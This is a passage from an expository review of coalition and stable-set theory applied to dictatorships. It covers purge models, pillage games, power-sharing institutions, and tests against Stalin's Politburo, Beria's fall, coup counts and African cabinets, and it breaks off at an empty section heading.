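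The farsighted stable set in the example still relies on conflicting expectations. Red leaves office expecting the general to choose Red, while Blue would leave expecting the general to choose Blue. Both moves lead to the same caretaker government, so at least one expectation must be wrong. Expectations also conflict in the largest consistent set, but there they are pessimistic, with each leader fearing a different choice.

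Dutta and Vohra require everyone to share one expectation about what will follow each outcome, regardless of how that outcome was reached. They call the result a rational expectations farsighted stable set. Two answers are then possible, depending on what people expect the general to do.

| Theory | Does Red stay in office? | Does Blue stay in office? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical stable set | Yes | Yes |
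| Largest consistent set | Yes | Yes |
| Farsighted stable set | No | No |
| Shared expectation that the general will choose Red | No | Yes |
| Shared expectation that the general will choose Blue | Yes | No |

Dutta and Vohra also require maximality, which means a group expected to move must not have a better move available. If the general slightly prefers Blue, Red should stay in office and Blue should hand over power. But the farsighted stable set still excludes Red's government, because it allows Red to hope for a choice the general would not make. The largest consistent set still includes Blue's government, because it allows Blue to fear that choice.

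*Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2019) addresses this second problem by studying when farsighted stable sets also satisfy maximality. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited* (Newton, 2020) gives a counterexample to a lemma in the earlier paper's proof and an extra condition under which the lemma holds.

Shared expectations can greatly narrow the possible outcomes. In one of Dutta and Vohra's examples, a ruler with a veto needs at least one of two colleagues to win a prize worth 1. A farsighted stable set can give the ruler 0.6 and allow any division of the remaining 0.4 between the colleagues, but only if people expect different agreements to follow the same breakdown in talks. With shared expectations, Dutta and Vohra find a stable set with only three divisions. In one, the ruler gets 0.6 and each colleague gets 0.2. In the other two, the ruler gets 0.8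 and one of the colleagues gets 0.2.

Real rivals may not share expectations. Red and Blue might both be confident of the general's support, and politicians often make this kind of mistake. *Farsighted Stability with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Bloch and van den Nouweland, 2017) lets people disagree about what will follow and proves that farsighted stable sets then always exist.

Dutta and Vohra's approach helps to explain who remains after a purge in the purge model. Suppose four generals have powers of 2.5, 3, 4 and 5. Any three of them could remove the fourth and then hold together. The stable set contains all four groups of three, so we can predict that one general will be removed, but not which one. Shared expectations and ordinary maximality do not determine which one either, because each group of three is already making its best move.

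Dutta and Vohra therefore add a stronger condition. A planned move fails if some of the people it needs could join others in a move that would be better for everyone taking part. If the generals with powers 3, 4 and 5 plan to purge the weakest, who has 2.5, then those with 3 and 4 can do better by joining him against the general with 5. Only the group with the least total power, {2.5, 3, 4}, is safe from such a countermove. With generic powers, Dutta and Vohra's condition always selects the same ultimate ruling coalition as the four axioms of Acemoglu and colleagues.

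### When wealth is power

In the purge model, losers are eliminated for good. Jordan (2006), in *Pillage and property*, studied pillage games, a form of anarchy in which losers stay. Any group can take wealth from a less powerful group, at no cost and with certain success. In his leading example, a group's power is its total wealth, so taking wealth from a rival also transfers power.

Only the people who would gain or lose from an act of plunder fight over it. If three people share a total wealth of 1, the only stable set contains nine allocations.

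| Type of allocation | Stable allocations |
|---|---|
| One person has everything | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) |
| Two people have half each | (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, ½, ½) |
| One has half and the others a quarter each | (½, ¼, ¼), (¼, ½, ¼), (¼, ¼, ½) |

None of the other eight allocations defeats (½, ¼, ¼). The first person cannot take everything, because the other two together have just as much wealth, and those two cannot take the first person's half for the same reason. Neither of them can take the other's quarter, because they are equally strong. The remaining four allocations would require someone with a quarter to take wealth from the person with half, who is stronger.

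The first person can still take the second person's quarter, which leads to (¾, 0, ¼). This allocation is outside the stable set because the first person can then take the rest. But the first person wanted that outcome from the start, so Harsanyi's objection applies in full.

The third person could prevent this by helping the second at the start, since together they have enough to resist. Jordan showed that the stable set remains stable under farsighted reasoning if bystanders act on how they expect a conflict to end. Dutta and Vohra object that a group's ability to make a move should not depend on what people expect to happen later. If bystanders stay out until someone attacks them, the only farsighted stable set is the core. For three people, the core consists of the first six allocations in the table, so (½, ¼, ¼) is no longer safe.

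This is partly a disagreement about how people behave. The purge model avoids the disagreement by counting anyone who does not support a purge as opposing it.

An equal split among three people is not stable under either theory, because any two can take the third person's share and have half each. Four people with a quarter each are safer. If two of them take and split a third person's quarter, they have ⅜ each and the fourth person still has ¼. Either of the two could then take the fourth person's quarter alone, reach ⅝, and plunder the other. Each would have to trust the other not to do this, so at least one has reason to refuse the first attack.

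With their stronger condition, Dutta and Vohra find a stable set made up of equal splits among 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on players. Under majority rule, committees whose members have exactly equal votes last at the same sizes.

### No stable set, or several

In Jordan's example, people differ only in wealth. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) also let people have fixed strength that nobody can take away. They found that with three people there is at most one stable set, and often none. The results are easiest to see when only A has fixed strength.

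| A's fixed strength | Number of stable allocations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| Above 0 but below ⅓ | No stable set |
| From ⅓ to just below 1 | 6 |
| Exactly 1 | 4 |
| Above 1 | 1, in which A has everything |

A player with extra strength does not always get extra wealth. If A's fixed strength is ½, one stable allocation gives A a quarter of the wealth and the other two players ⅜ each. A's total power is then ¾, the same as theirs combined.

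A stable set may not exist. Suppose A's fixed strength is 0.2, and B has wealth of 0.6, C has 0.35 and A has 0.05. A and C together are just strong enough to resist B. But C is stronger than A, so C can take most of A's wealth, and can always take a bit more of whatever remains. A stable set would need to include the end of this process, where A has nothing. But A then has nothing to defend and stays out of the next fight, so B can take everything from C. Because the only possible end point is unsafe, no stable set exists in this example.

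When no stable set exists, the theory makes no prediction, which is different from predicting endless conflict. Kerber and colleagues see this as an obstacle to testing the theory and suggest that power may need to depend on wealth in a more complex way.

Rowat and Kerber (2014) showed in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* that a three-person game has at most one stable set, with no more than 15 allocations, if it meets three conditions. Power must not depend on a person's identity, it must change smoothly with wealth, and adding anyone with some power must make a group stronger.

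Jordan and Obadia (2015), in *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, studied contests in which the larger side wins and wealth only breaks ties. They found that there is exactly one stable set with two or three people, and that no stable set treats everyone alike when the number of people is even and at least four.

A pillage game can also have several stable sets. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) gives an example with one strong person and three weaker ones. The strong person can take everything except at four particular divisions of wealth, where the other three are exactly strong enough to resist. These four divisions defeat one another in a cycle. One stable set contains the first and third, and another contains the second and fourth. Both also include the division that gives the strong person everything.

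For larger groups, MacKenzie and colleagues constructed games with up to 2^((n−1)/3) stable sets, where n is the number of people. Power alone cannot determine which of these sets applies, but a society's customs might, since von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of a stable set as a "standard of behavior". In the purge model, generic powers determine a single outcome.

### Procedure, promises and time

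Theories of stable sets specify which groups can change an outcome, but not who speaks first or how people vote. Rowat and Kerber defend this omission by arguing that, without strong institutions, rivals would also fight over the procedure. The order of proposals and votes makes no difference in the purge model when powers are generic, but in a three-way duel the order of fire can decide who survives.

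The theories also differ on whether promises are binding. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to explain binding agreements, while in Chwe's theory and the purge model, people cannot make them. Many political promises fall in between, because people can break them but face penalties for doing so. Like Markov strategies, Dutta and Vohra's shared expectations leave out one such penalty, the loss of a reputation for keeping promises.

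Neither the farsighted theories nor the 2008 model accounts for how long people spend between outcomes. A ruler who expects to be purged in ten years might still support a purge today if the years in between were profitable enough. The theories also identify outcomes that could last, but they don't show that people will ever reach them.

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies both questions in a model where groups repeatedly make and cancel agreements. The total payoff is highest when one agreement covers everybody. Heitzig proves that such an agreement lasts once people reach it, however patient they are. They are certain to reach it if there are only three of them or if they are impatient enough. Larger groups of more patient people might keep moving among partial agreements forever, since patient people lose little by waiting for a better share. Heitzig rules out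 cycles that follow a fixed schedule, but whether people could cycle at random is unknown.

Patience therefore has a different effect here than in the bargain between the ruler and the provincial commander, where it made a promise easier to keep. But Heitzig's players create gains by joining, while the rulers in the purge model divide a fixed income and gain by removing one another. His result that full cooperation lasts therefore does not show that the rulers' coalition will last.

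## Leaders, inner circles and promises not to purge

A dictator usually appoints his colleagues, pays them and knows more than they do about what the government is doing. They depend on his promises of income and safety, which no court will enforce. He needs them to believe those promises because he can't defeat every rival alone.

### Power gathered out of sight

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), Milan Svolik modelled a leader who can use his position to take power from his allies, for example by putting his own men in charge of the palace guard. The allies see only imperfect signs of what he has done, and they can threaten him only with a coup.

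Suppose a seat beside the leader is worth 100 to an ally and loses 25 each time the leader secretly takes more power. A successful coup restores the seat's full value, and a failed one leaves the ally with nothing.

| Times the leader has taken power | Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of joining a coup | Value of staying loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90 | 100 |
| 1 | 80% | 80 | 75 |
| 2 | 60% | 60 | 50 |
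| 3 | 20% | 20 | 25 |

Allies who could see everything the leader did would rebel after his first step. But if they only suspect he has taken it, they risk rebelling against an innocent leader. That would leave them 10 worse off, while removing a guilty one would leave them only 5 better off, so they should rebel only if they are more than two-thirds sure he is guilty. A leader who keeps the signs ambiguous may therefore get through the first two steps. After the third, his allies would rather put up with him than rebel, even if they knew everything.

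Svolik calls a regime a contested dictatorship while the allies can still threaten the leader, and an established dictatorship once they can't. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, attribute the leader's success to his allies' poor information combined with his inability to commit. The three-faction ruling party, which replaces a leader when his faction's power reaches 7, avoids the information problem because everyone can see how strong each faction is.

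Councils and parties can give a ruler's allies better information. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, note that an ally who receives no money can't tell whether a crisis has left the government with nothing to share or the ruler has kept it all. If the ruler has to meet his allies regularly under fixed rules, they learn more about the government's income and notice if he breaks the rules. This makes them less likely to overthrow an honest ruler by mistake.

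But Boix and Svolik find that a council helps only if the allies could plausibly rebel. In their model, a rebellion succeeds if more than a share q of the allies join. A loyal ally receives b if the ruler survives, and nothing if he falls. A challenger offers each rebel θ, and rebels pay a penalty r if they fail. Each ally has a slightly different impression of the offer. An ally who is just undecided has no idea whether his colleagues are keener than he is, so he treats every level of support as equally likely and expects the rebellion to fail with probability q. Loyalty is then worth qb and rebellion θ − qr, so he rebels if

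θ > q(b + r)

Let b be 4 and r be 6. If half of the allies must join, a challenger has to offer more than 5 to bring down a ruler who pays his allies, but only more than 3 if the ruler pays them nothing. A challenger who offers 4 threatens only a ruler who cheats. If the ruler becomes so strong that 90% of the allies must join, the two figures rise to 9 and 5.4. A challenger who offers 4 can then no longer bring him down, so the ruler can stop paying. Even if a council told the allies exactly what he had done, they couldn't do anything about it.

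Meng similarly argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions bind a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers and leaves the leader less control over power and resources. By this standard, command of a ministry may protect an ally much better than a seat in a parliament that controls nothing.

### Why a leader may want a council that can depose him

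In Svolik's model, the leader already has allies when he starts to cheat them. Myerson asks how a leader could recruit allies at all. In his 2008 model, a ruler needs captains to fight challengers, who arrive at random times. Between battles he can govern without the captains, so he is tempted to stop paying them.

In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler collects 90 a year, and a challenger appears every five years on average. Fighting a battle costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. In equilibrium, rulers and challengers each have 30 captains and an even chance of winning. A captain will fight only if he expects to receive 2.5 a year, so the ruler pays out 75 a year and keeps 15.

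The ruler's position is worth his yearly income divided by the sum of the discount rate and his yearly risk of defeat. If he keeps paying, the risk is 0.2 × ½ = 0.1, and his position is worth 15/(0.05 + 0.1) = 100. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 but will lose to the next challenger, so his position is worth 90/(0.05 + 0.2) = 360. He will therefore cheat unless cheating has a worse consequence than losing the next battle.

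Myerson compares three ways of organising the captains:

- **An absolute ruler** deals with each captain separately. If he cheats one, only that captain finds out and deserts.
- **A ruler with a weak court** has captains who meet and talk. If he cheats one, they all desert him, but he stays in office until the next challenger arrives.
- **A ruler with a strong court** loses office as soon as his captains lose confidence in him.

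With a strong court, cheating is worth nothing and honesty is worth 100, so the captains can believe the ruler's promise. With a weak court, cheating is worth 360, so they can't. An absolute ruler can also drop some of his captains without alarming the others. Even on the eve of a battle, he would like to keep only about 21 of the 30. The captains can foresee this, so nobody joins him against rivals of that size. For the same reason, he can't recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 12 captains, and a ruler with a weak court can't recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 16.

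A leader who can be deposed is better able to win power because, like a general who disarms, he gives up some safety to become acceptable as a partner. The court needs no written constitution, since an empty chair at a banquet may be enough for the other guests to realize that something is wrong.

The captains could use the same threat to demand more money. If they insist on equal shares, each new recruit costs more, and rival groups in the example settle at 18 captains instead of 30. Whether they demand this depends on what they expect of one another. Myerson thinks a leader can shape those expectations when he recruits them. Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations decide much when the stakes are so high, and put more weight on who holds power and what supporters receive. On their view, a council rule that lets members dismiss the leader is useless unless the members are also strong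 enough to do it.

An ally may also be strong enough to take the leader's place. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which a dictator's right-hand man can attempt a coup. The leader must then be able to trust his ally's promises too.

### Loyalty from people who are easy to replace

Uncertainty about a challenger can also keep insecure supporters loyal. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, distinguishes the selectorate, everyone with some part in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the members whose support keeps the leader in power. As Egorov and Sonin explain, members of the winning coalition stay with the leader because they can't be sure of a place in a challenger's coalition. A challenger has to offer them extra to make up for that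 risk.

A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a leader has 120 million a year and needs ten supporters. A challenger can give them all of it in the first year, or 12 million each. After that, he chooses his supporters at random from the selectorate, so each defector has a chance c of a place in any later year, at the same pay x that the current leader offers. At β = 0.9, a supporter stays loyal if

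10x ≥ 12 + 9cx, or x ≥ 12/(10 − 9c)

| Size of the selectorate | Chance c of a later place | Pay needed for each supporter | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 12 million | Nothing |
| 20 | 50% | 2.2 million | 98 million |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.2 million | 108 million |

The leader keeps more when his supporters are easier to replace, but this calculation assumes that he won't replace them himself. In the theory, he already knows which supporters he likes best, while a challenger doesn't yet know. Without an advantage like this, supporters would have as much to fear from him as from the challenger. Myerson reaches the opposite conclusion about an absolute ruler, who would have no reason to pay any captain he could replace for free. The same would apply to a ruler who could use AI systems instead of captains.

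Selectorate theory explains why a supporter might not desert, but it largely assumes that leaders will keep their own promises. Gehlbach and colleagues classify it as a theory of what institutions do once they exist. It doesn't explain why a leader would abide by those institutions.

### How good a promise has to be

In the earlier example, three rulers, A, B and C, have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. A would gain by helping B remove C if A could trust B not to purge A afterwards. No promise is perfectly safe, so whether A should help B depends on how likely A is to survive.

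Suppose A's place in the group of three is secure and brings a quarter of the income every year. At β = 0.9, this is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5 years of the group's whole income. If A and B remove C, A receives 3/7 of the income in the first year. In each later year, A survives with chance s or loses everything for good. A's expected total is then

3/7 + (3/7)(0.9s) + (3/7)(0.9s)² + … = (3/7)/(1 − 0.9s)

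A gains by joining only if this is more than 2.5, which requires 1 − 0.9s < 6/35, or s > 0.92. So although A's income would rise by 71%, A should refuse if the risk of being purged is more than about 8% a year. At that risk, A would last between twelve and thirteen years on average. A more patient ruler would join only if the risk were even lower.

The figure depends on several simplifications:

- The group of three is perfectly safe. If A also had a 5% risk of losing office there each year, a survival chance of 0.83 with B would be enough.
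- A is sure of the first year's income. If B might strike before A receives any of it, the survival chance has to be above 0.93.
- The risk is the same every year. In practice, B might be most dangerous in the first few months, or might become more dangerous as he gathers power.
- A cares only about average income, and being purged costs A nothing except future income. A ruler who expected to be shot would want a higher chance of survival.

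The calculation also takes s as given. B would gain another 51 million a year by removing A, so B's promise alone can't bring s anywhere near 0.92. Something else has to make the second purge impossible or deter B from attempting it.

### Where the security could come from

#### People who lose office but keep their votes

Acemoglu and colleagues compared dictatorships with democracies in their 2009 paper on juntas. In a democracy, people outside the government still count towards a majority. A and B can therefore govern without C and be safe from each other, just as they can if C keeps an army and may return.

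The excluded ruler, C, needs to keep only 1 of its original 5 units of power after losing office to protect A, because B then no longer has more than half of the total and can't purge A alone. In a dictatorship, though, B may be able to take that unit too.

Andrew Leber, Christopher Carothers and Matthew Reichert argue, according to the broadcaster PRI (2022), that a new leader is less likely to overturn power-sharing if an old guard of former leaders and party elders can still oversee him. They hold no office that he could take from them, but they have enough influence to help his colleagues resist. The protection they provide may be temporary, since they are usually old and he appoints the people who will retire after them.

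#### Parties that control careers

Magaloni argues that a lasting party can make a dictator's promises more credible if it controls access to important posts. An ally passed over this year then has a reason to wait instead of plotting, because the party can still promote him later. Regular changes of leader can also protect allies by removing each leader before he is strong enough to do without them. Both arrangements fail if the leader gains control of the party's appointments.

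#### Insiders who hear about each purge

In a 2011 model that Egorov and Sonin summarise, Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer divide citizens into insiders and outsiders. When the leadership seizes an insider's property, the other insiders learn of it and have a reason to defend one another. Outsiders don't hear about one another's losses, so the leadership can seize their property one person at a time.

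Whether a ruler profits from seizing an insider's wealth depends on how many people learn of it. Suppose he can seize 20 from one insider, and each person who learns of it, including the victim, stops investing, which costs him 1 a year in taxes from the following year on. At a discount factor of β = 0.9, each person's lost taxes are worth 9 today. The ruler therefore profits if one or two people find out, since he loses 9 or 18, but not if three do, since he loses 27. These insiders can punish him just by stopping investments that he taxes, whereas those in Svolik's model have to risk a coup.

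#### A shared past

Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, consider regimes that rebels founded by force. During a long war, a rebel leader has to give his commanders real control because it helps him win. Meng and Paine argue that a deal to share power is believable after the victory because the former fighters have long experience of one another. The commanders also come out of the war with troops of their own, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety comes from trust and how much from those troops.

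A leader may not want his supporters to feel perfectly safe. According to Egorov and Sonin, Myerson found in later work that random purges, combined with rewards for service, give an autocrat's supporters the best incentives. An ally like A would accept this only if purges were rare enough to keep his chance of survival above the level he needs.

### Can memory hold any coalition together?

Several of these arrangements depend on people remembering what a ruler did and treating him differently afterwards, which raises an objection to the purge models. Game theorists have shown that when patient people deal with one another indefinitely, the threat of later punishment can sustain almost any outcome that gives each person more than the minimum the others could hold them to. If this also holds for ruling coalitions, memory and reputation could keep almost any group together, and the models would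 rule out very little.

In *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2026), the economists Nageeb Ali and Ce Liu prove that a group of plotters is usually no harder to punish than an individual. A plot needs the consent of everyone in it, so making one member unwilling is enough to stop it. A threat to punish one plotter as a scapegoat and forgive the rest can therefore deter the whole group.

Ali and Liu illustrate this with the three people who can form only pairs and who keep leaving one partner for another. In their version, each person gets 3 with a favourite partner, 2 with the other and 1 alone. Suppose Ann and Bella share a room, and Bella is tempted to leave with Carol, her favourite. If everyone expects that Ann and Carol would then share from the next month on, leaving gives Bella 3 for one month and 1 in every later month, while staying gives her 2 every month. She stays if β is at least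 one half. If Bella does leave, the same kind of threat keeps Ann and Carol together while they punish her.

The method also works for the three rulers, provided that those who lose office keep their power and can return. Without memory, A and B would remove C and govern together. But if everyone expects B and C to govern without A from the year after such a removal, A would receive 51 million once and then nothing, instead of 30 million every year. A therefore refuses to remove C if β is above about 0.42. If B later tried to govern with A again, A and C could govern without B. All three can therefore stay in office, but so can A and B alone if people expect that instead. In this setting the objection is right, and the rulers' powers no longer determine who governs.

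Permanent purges change this, because Ali and Liu assume that people face the same choices in every period, whatever they did before. Once B has removed both C and A, nobody is left to punish B. Even if members remember past purges, the strongest of the generals with 3, 4, 5 and 10 can't deter the other three with the prospect that one of them would be purged next as a punishment. Two of the three would have to carry out that purge, and as long as members are patient and divide income by power, the weaker of those two would refuse, just as A refuses to help B remove C. The threat might be more convincing if the survivors could fine the scapegoat instead of purging him.

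Scapegoating also fails against people whose interests are exactly the same. If two brothers always gain and lose together, nobody can punish one and spare the other, so they act as a single player. Money could have this effect on any group, since plotters could share their gains until everyone was satisfied, but Ali and Liu find that it depends on whether others can see the payments.

In their example, a firm can buy everything it needs from either of two suppliers, for a total gain of 10 in each period. In a single round, the firm can play the suppliers off against each other and keep all 10. With repeated dealings and β = 2/3, the firm can instead get 4 and each supplier 3. If the firm makes a separate deal with one supplier and keeps at least 4, the suppliers get nothing in later periods. The disloyal supplier would then earn at most 6 once, which is worth less than 3 in every period.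 If the firm keeps less than 4, nobody reacts, and the firm has lost money.

This scheme requires everyone to know how the two divided the money. If they can hide the split, the firm can give the disloyal supplier all 10 in the first period and keep everything from then on. Averaged over time, the supplier gets 3.3 instead of 3 and the firm gets 6.7 instead of 4. Ali and Liu prove that no other scheme can prevent such deals, so the firm ends up with the whole gain. They also find that in repeated negotiations where some members have a veto, memory can support fairly equal shares, but secret payments destabilise them and the members with a veto can take everything.

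Secret payments would be even more disruptive for the three rulers. Suppose again that losers keep their power, and that any two rulers can secretly divide the full 120 million. By Ali and Liu's theorem, a lasting arrangement would have to give every pair at least 120 million, which would take 180 million in total. The rulers have only 120 million, so some pair can always gain from a secret deal, however patient the rulers are and however well they remember.

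## How well the models fit real regimes

Forty people joined the Politburo, the highest committee of the Soviet Communist Party, between 1919 and 1952. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin use their fates as an example in the 2008 paper. By their count, 28 were dead by the end of 1952. The Politburo had ordered the execution of 17, two had killed themselves, one had died in prison just after his arrest, and one had been assassinated. The other seven apparently died of natural causes. Only Grigory Petrovsky had left the committee and was still alive.

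These figures from Stalin's Politburo support the basic model's assumption that purges are permanent. They don't show whether the members' relative power determined who died.

### Stalin's Politburo

The 2008 paper applies the model to this history with a hypothetical Politburo of five members, whose powers are 3, 4, 5, 10 and, for Stalin, 20. Like the five generals with the same powers, all five stay until one of them dies, because no smaller group that could carry out a purge would hold together afterwards.

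Acemoglu and colleagues chose the numbers in the Stalin example to illustrate a history they already knew. The example works only if Stalin's power is between 19 and 22. Above 22, he could remove the other four by himself. Just below 19, he and three of his colleagues could safely remove the weakest member. An error of 3% in the estimates could change the prediction, and nobody can measure a Soviet leader's influence that precisely.

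The paper applies the example to three episodes. The first begins with the suicides of Mikhail Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze, which in the paper's account upset the balance and led to a wave of executions. The paper's dates for these deaths are wrong. Tomsky shot himself in August 1936, and Ordzhonikidze died in February 1937.

The purge had already begun when Tomsky and Ordzhonikidze died. Tomsky had lost his Politburo seat in 1930, and he killed himself after defendants at the first Moscow show trial named him as an accomplice. By the time Ordzhonikidze died, the police had arrested his brother, and a court had condemned his deputy. The two suicides look more like results of the purge than causes of it. The outcome doesn't match the model either. Stalin should have removed all the others once one of the four colleagues was gone, but Molotov, Kaganovich, Voroshilov and Mikoian kept their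 seats.

The second episode is a better example of a power shock, a change in members' powers that none of them chose. Andrei Zhdanov died of heart disease in 1948, and his rivals Malenkov and Beria then helped destroy his associates. The model again predicts that Stalin would have ended up ruling alone, but the only Politburo member to die in this purge was Nikolai Voznesensky, in 1950.

The third episode starts in October 1952, when Stalin publicly attacked Molotov and Mikoian. According to the 2008 paper, the other leaders stood firm and prevented a trial, as one would expect if they could still restrain him. *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, a history of Soviet and Chinese power struggles, instead reports that historians agree Stalin intended to liquidate the older leaders, and that he died before he could finish.

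In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik also describes Stalin as beyond his colleagues' control after the purges of the 1930s. In the example, Stalin's power would then be above 22, so the coalition of five could not have existed.

### The fall of Beria

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Without his 20, the members with 3, 4 and 5 in the example remove the one with 10, whom the 2008 paper identifies as the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. Beria's colleagues arrested him that June and had him shot in December.

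Part of the historical record fits this explanation well. In the model, the strongest contender can't make himself safe by doing favours, and Beria worked hard to win his colleagues over without reassuring them. He freed Molotov's wife from prison, cleared the name of Kaganovich's dead brother and suggested building country houses for the leadership. He also ended some of Stalin's worst abuses, and *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* finds few real differences between his policies and those of his colleagues. But they feared that popular reforms would make him too powerful, and Khrushchev later said that Beria's friendliness had made him suspicious.

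But the outcome depended on people outside the committee and on who moved first, not simply on the sum of the members' powers. A majority could not vote Beria out, because he controlled the political police and his guards might have arrested them first. The plotters needed army officers to hide in a room next to the meeting and seize him, and one marshal had already refused the job.

Beria's colleagues also had a motive that the model leaves out. He had access to police files that could implicate them in the crimes of the Stalin years, which would have made even a weak man dangerous. He denied ordering surveillance of the leadership, and there is no reliable evidence that he was planning a coup, but the possibility was enough to frighten them.

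We don't know how most of the plotters reached their decision. The committee, by then called the Presidium, had ten members, and one of the officers involved thought that only four of them had expected the arrest. Khrushchev gave one account with no formal vote and another in which everyone raised a hand. He also claimed that Kaganovich agreed only after hearing that a majority was already in favour. That would fit Tullock's account of how the undecided rush to join a winning plot, but Kaganovich denied Khrushchev's claim. One of Malenkov's assistants claimed that Khrushchev and Bulganin had been plotting with Beria until Malenkov threatened them.

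The prediction also depends on how strong we think Malenkov was. Suppose he is the member with power 5. That may be too low, because he was prime minister and many contemporaries thought he had at least as much authority as Beria. The prediction changes once his power passes 7, because he then outweighs the members with 3 and 4 combined, and they can no longer trust him after Beria has gone. If his power is 8, for example, the lasting coalition with the least total power is {3, 8, 10}, so Beria stays and the member with 4 loses his place.

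The survivors did not hold together for long either. Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955. Two years later Khrushchev drove him out of the leadership along with Molotov and Kaganovich, and in 1964 Khrushchev's own colleagues removed him. A plausible explanation is that Khrushchev changed the balance of power by taking over the party organisation, but the basic model doesn't predict such changes. All four men also lived on in retirement or minor posts. After Beria, a member could lose a power struggle and survive, which weakened the model's reason for caution.

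### How dictators lose office

A single famous case can't show how common such struggles are. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian rulers who held office for at least a day and lost it by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and he could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the ruler lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders ("coup") | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
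| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik's 303 rulers exclude everyone who died naturally in office or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession, though Egorov and Sonin describe them simply as authoritarian rulers. He counts removal by any insider as a "coup", whether or not soldiers took part. Some cases are a matter of judgement, such as Khrushchev's fall in 1964, which Svolik includes although the party's Central Committee formally approved it.

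Gehlbach and colleagues also report Svolik's finding that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions. If these are roughly the same cases as the nonconstitutional removals, insiders forced out a little under half of all departing rulers, still far more than popular uprisings did.

The count supports the models' starting assumption that a dictator's closest colleagues are his greatest danger. But it doesn't show which coalitions last, because it records only the falls of rulers and leaves out the groups that stayed together. A ruler who purged twenty ministers and then died of natural causes would not appear in it. To test the purge model, one would need to know how the rulers who fell differed from those who didn't.

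### Broad cabinets in Africa

Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2015), in *How Is Power Shared in Africa?*, studied who shares power instead of who loses it. They compared each ethnic group's share of cabinet posts since independence with its share of the population. The two shares were close, even when they counted only the most powerful ministries. According to Quartz's *African governments are surprisingly ethnically inclusive*, the study covered 15 countries, and the leader's own group held about two extra posts in a cabinet of 25.

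This is hard to reconcile with the purge model if we treat ethnic groups as the coalition's members and population as their power. Suppose a country has five groups, with 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of the population. Under majority rule, the lasting coalition with the least total power consists of the groups with 25%, 20% and 8%. It excludes the largest group because that group would outweigh the two smaller partners it needs.

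| Group's share of the population | Posts if shared by population | Posts in the purge model |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9 | 0 |
| 25% | 6 | 12 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 |
| 12% | 3 | 0 |
| 8% | 2 | 4 |

Francois and colleagues find a pattern much closer to the middle column. The model's rule for dividing the gains fits reasonably well, since members receive posts in proportion to their numbers, but the model predicts poorly who gets into the coalition.

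Francois and colleagues explain the broad cabinets by two threats to the leader. Outsiders may start a revolution, which gives the leader a reason to include them, and insiders may attempt a coup. The basic model assumes that removal is permanent, which fits poorly here because an ethnic group that loses its ministers still has its people and sometimes its own fighters.

The purge model might still apply to struggles among individual politicians. A president who replaces a dangerous minister with someone from the same ethnic group has carried out a purge, but it would not show up in a study of ethnic shares because the cabinet's ethnic balance is unchanged. A post may also carry less power than its title suggests, although the finding for senior ministries makes it less likely that the leaders were only handing out minor jobs.

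*Authoritarian elites* (Newson and Trebbi, 2018) argues against the winner-take-all picture with evidence from sub-Saharan Africa and China. Newson and Trebbi also tried to map the inner circle of North Korea's much more secretive government. They used lists of attendees at official events, collected from state media, to follow the factions around Kim Jong Un as he consolidated power after his father's death.

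Lists of who appears in public and whom the media mention are useful because a researcher can collect them without knowing who will later lose office. But Kim's government decides who is on them. A general may vanish from the lists because Kim has already decided to purge him, in which case his absence reflects that decision rather than the weakness that led to it.

### When leaders purge

A purge is most likely to provoke a coup when a dictator's officers are most dangerous. Koga, in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, argues that dictators wait to purge until the elite is temporarily unable to organise against them, and that coups create such moments. After a successful coup, the new ruler faces an elite that hasn't had time to regroup. A failed coup also leaves the surviving elite in disarray.

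Koga, who later published as Jun Koga Sudduth, tested this argument with data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003. The results supported it for both kinds of coup.

The purge model can also explain why one removal leads to another. A coup removes at least one member from the ruling coalition, and by Proposition 2 losing any member breaks a self-enforcing coalition. But Koga's dictators take advantage of poor coordination, while members in the purge model always coordinate perfectly.

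Under the purge model, purges after a coup should stop once the group reaches a new self-enforcing coalition, even if its members are still disorganised. If Koga is right, purges should become rarer as the elite recovers its ability to act together, whatever the balance of power. Counting purges can't show which explanation is right without also measuring each member's power.

### China's Central Military Commission

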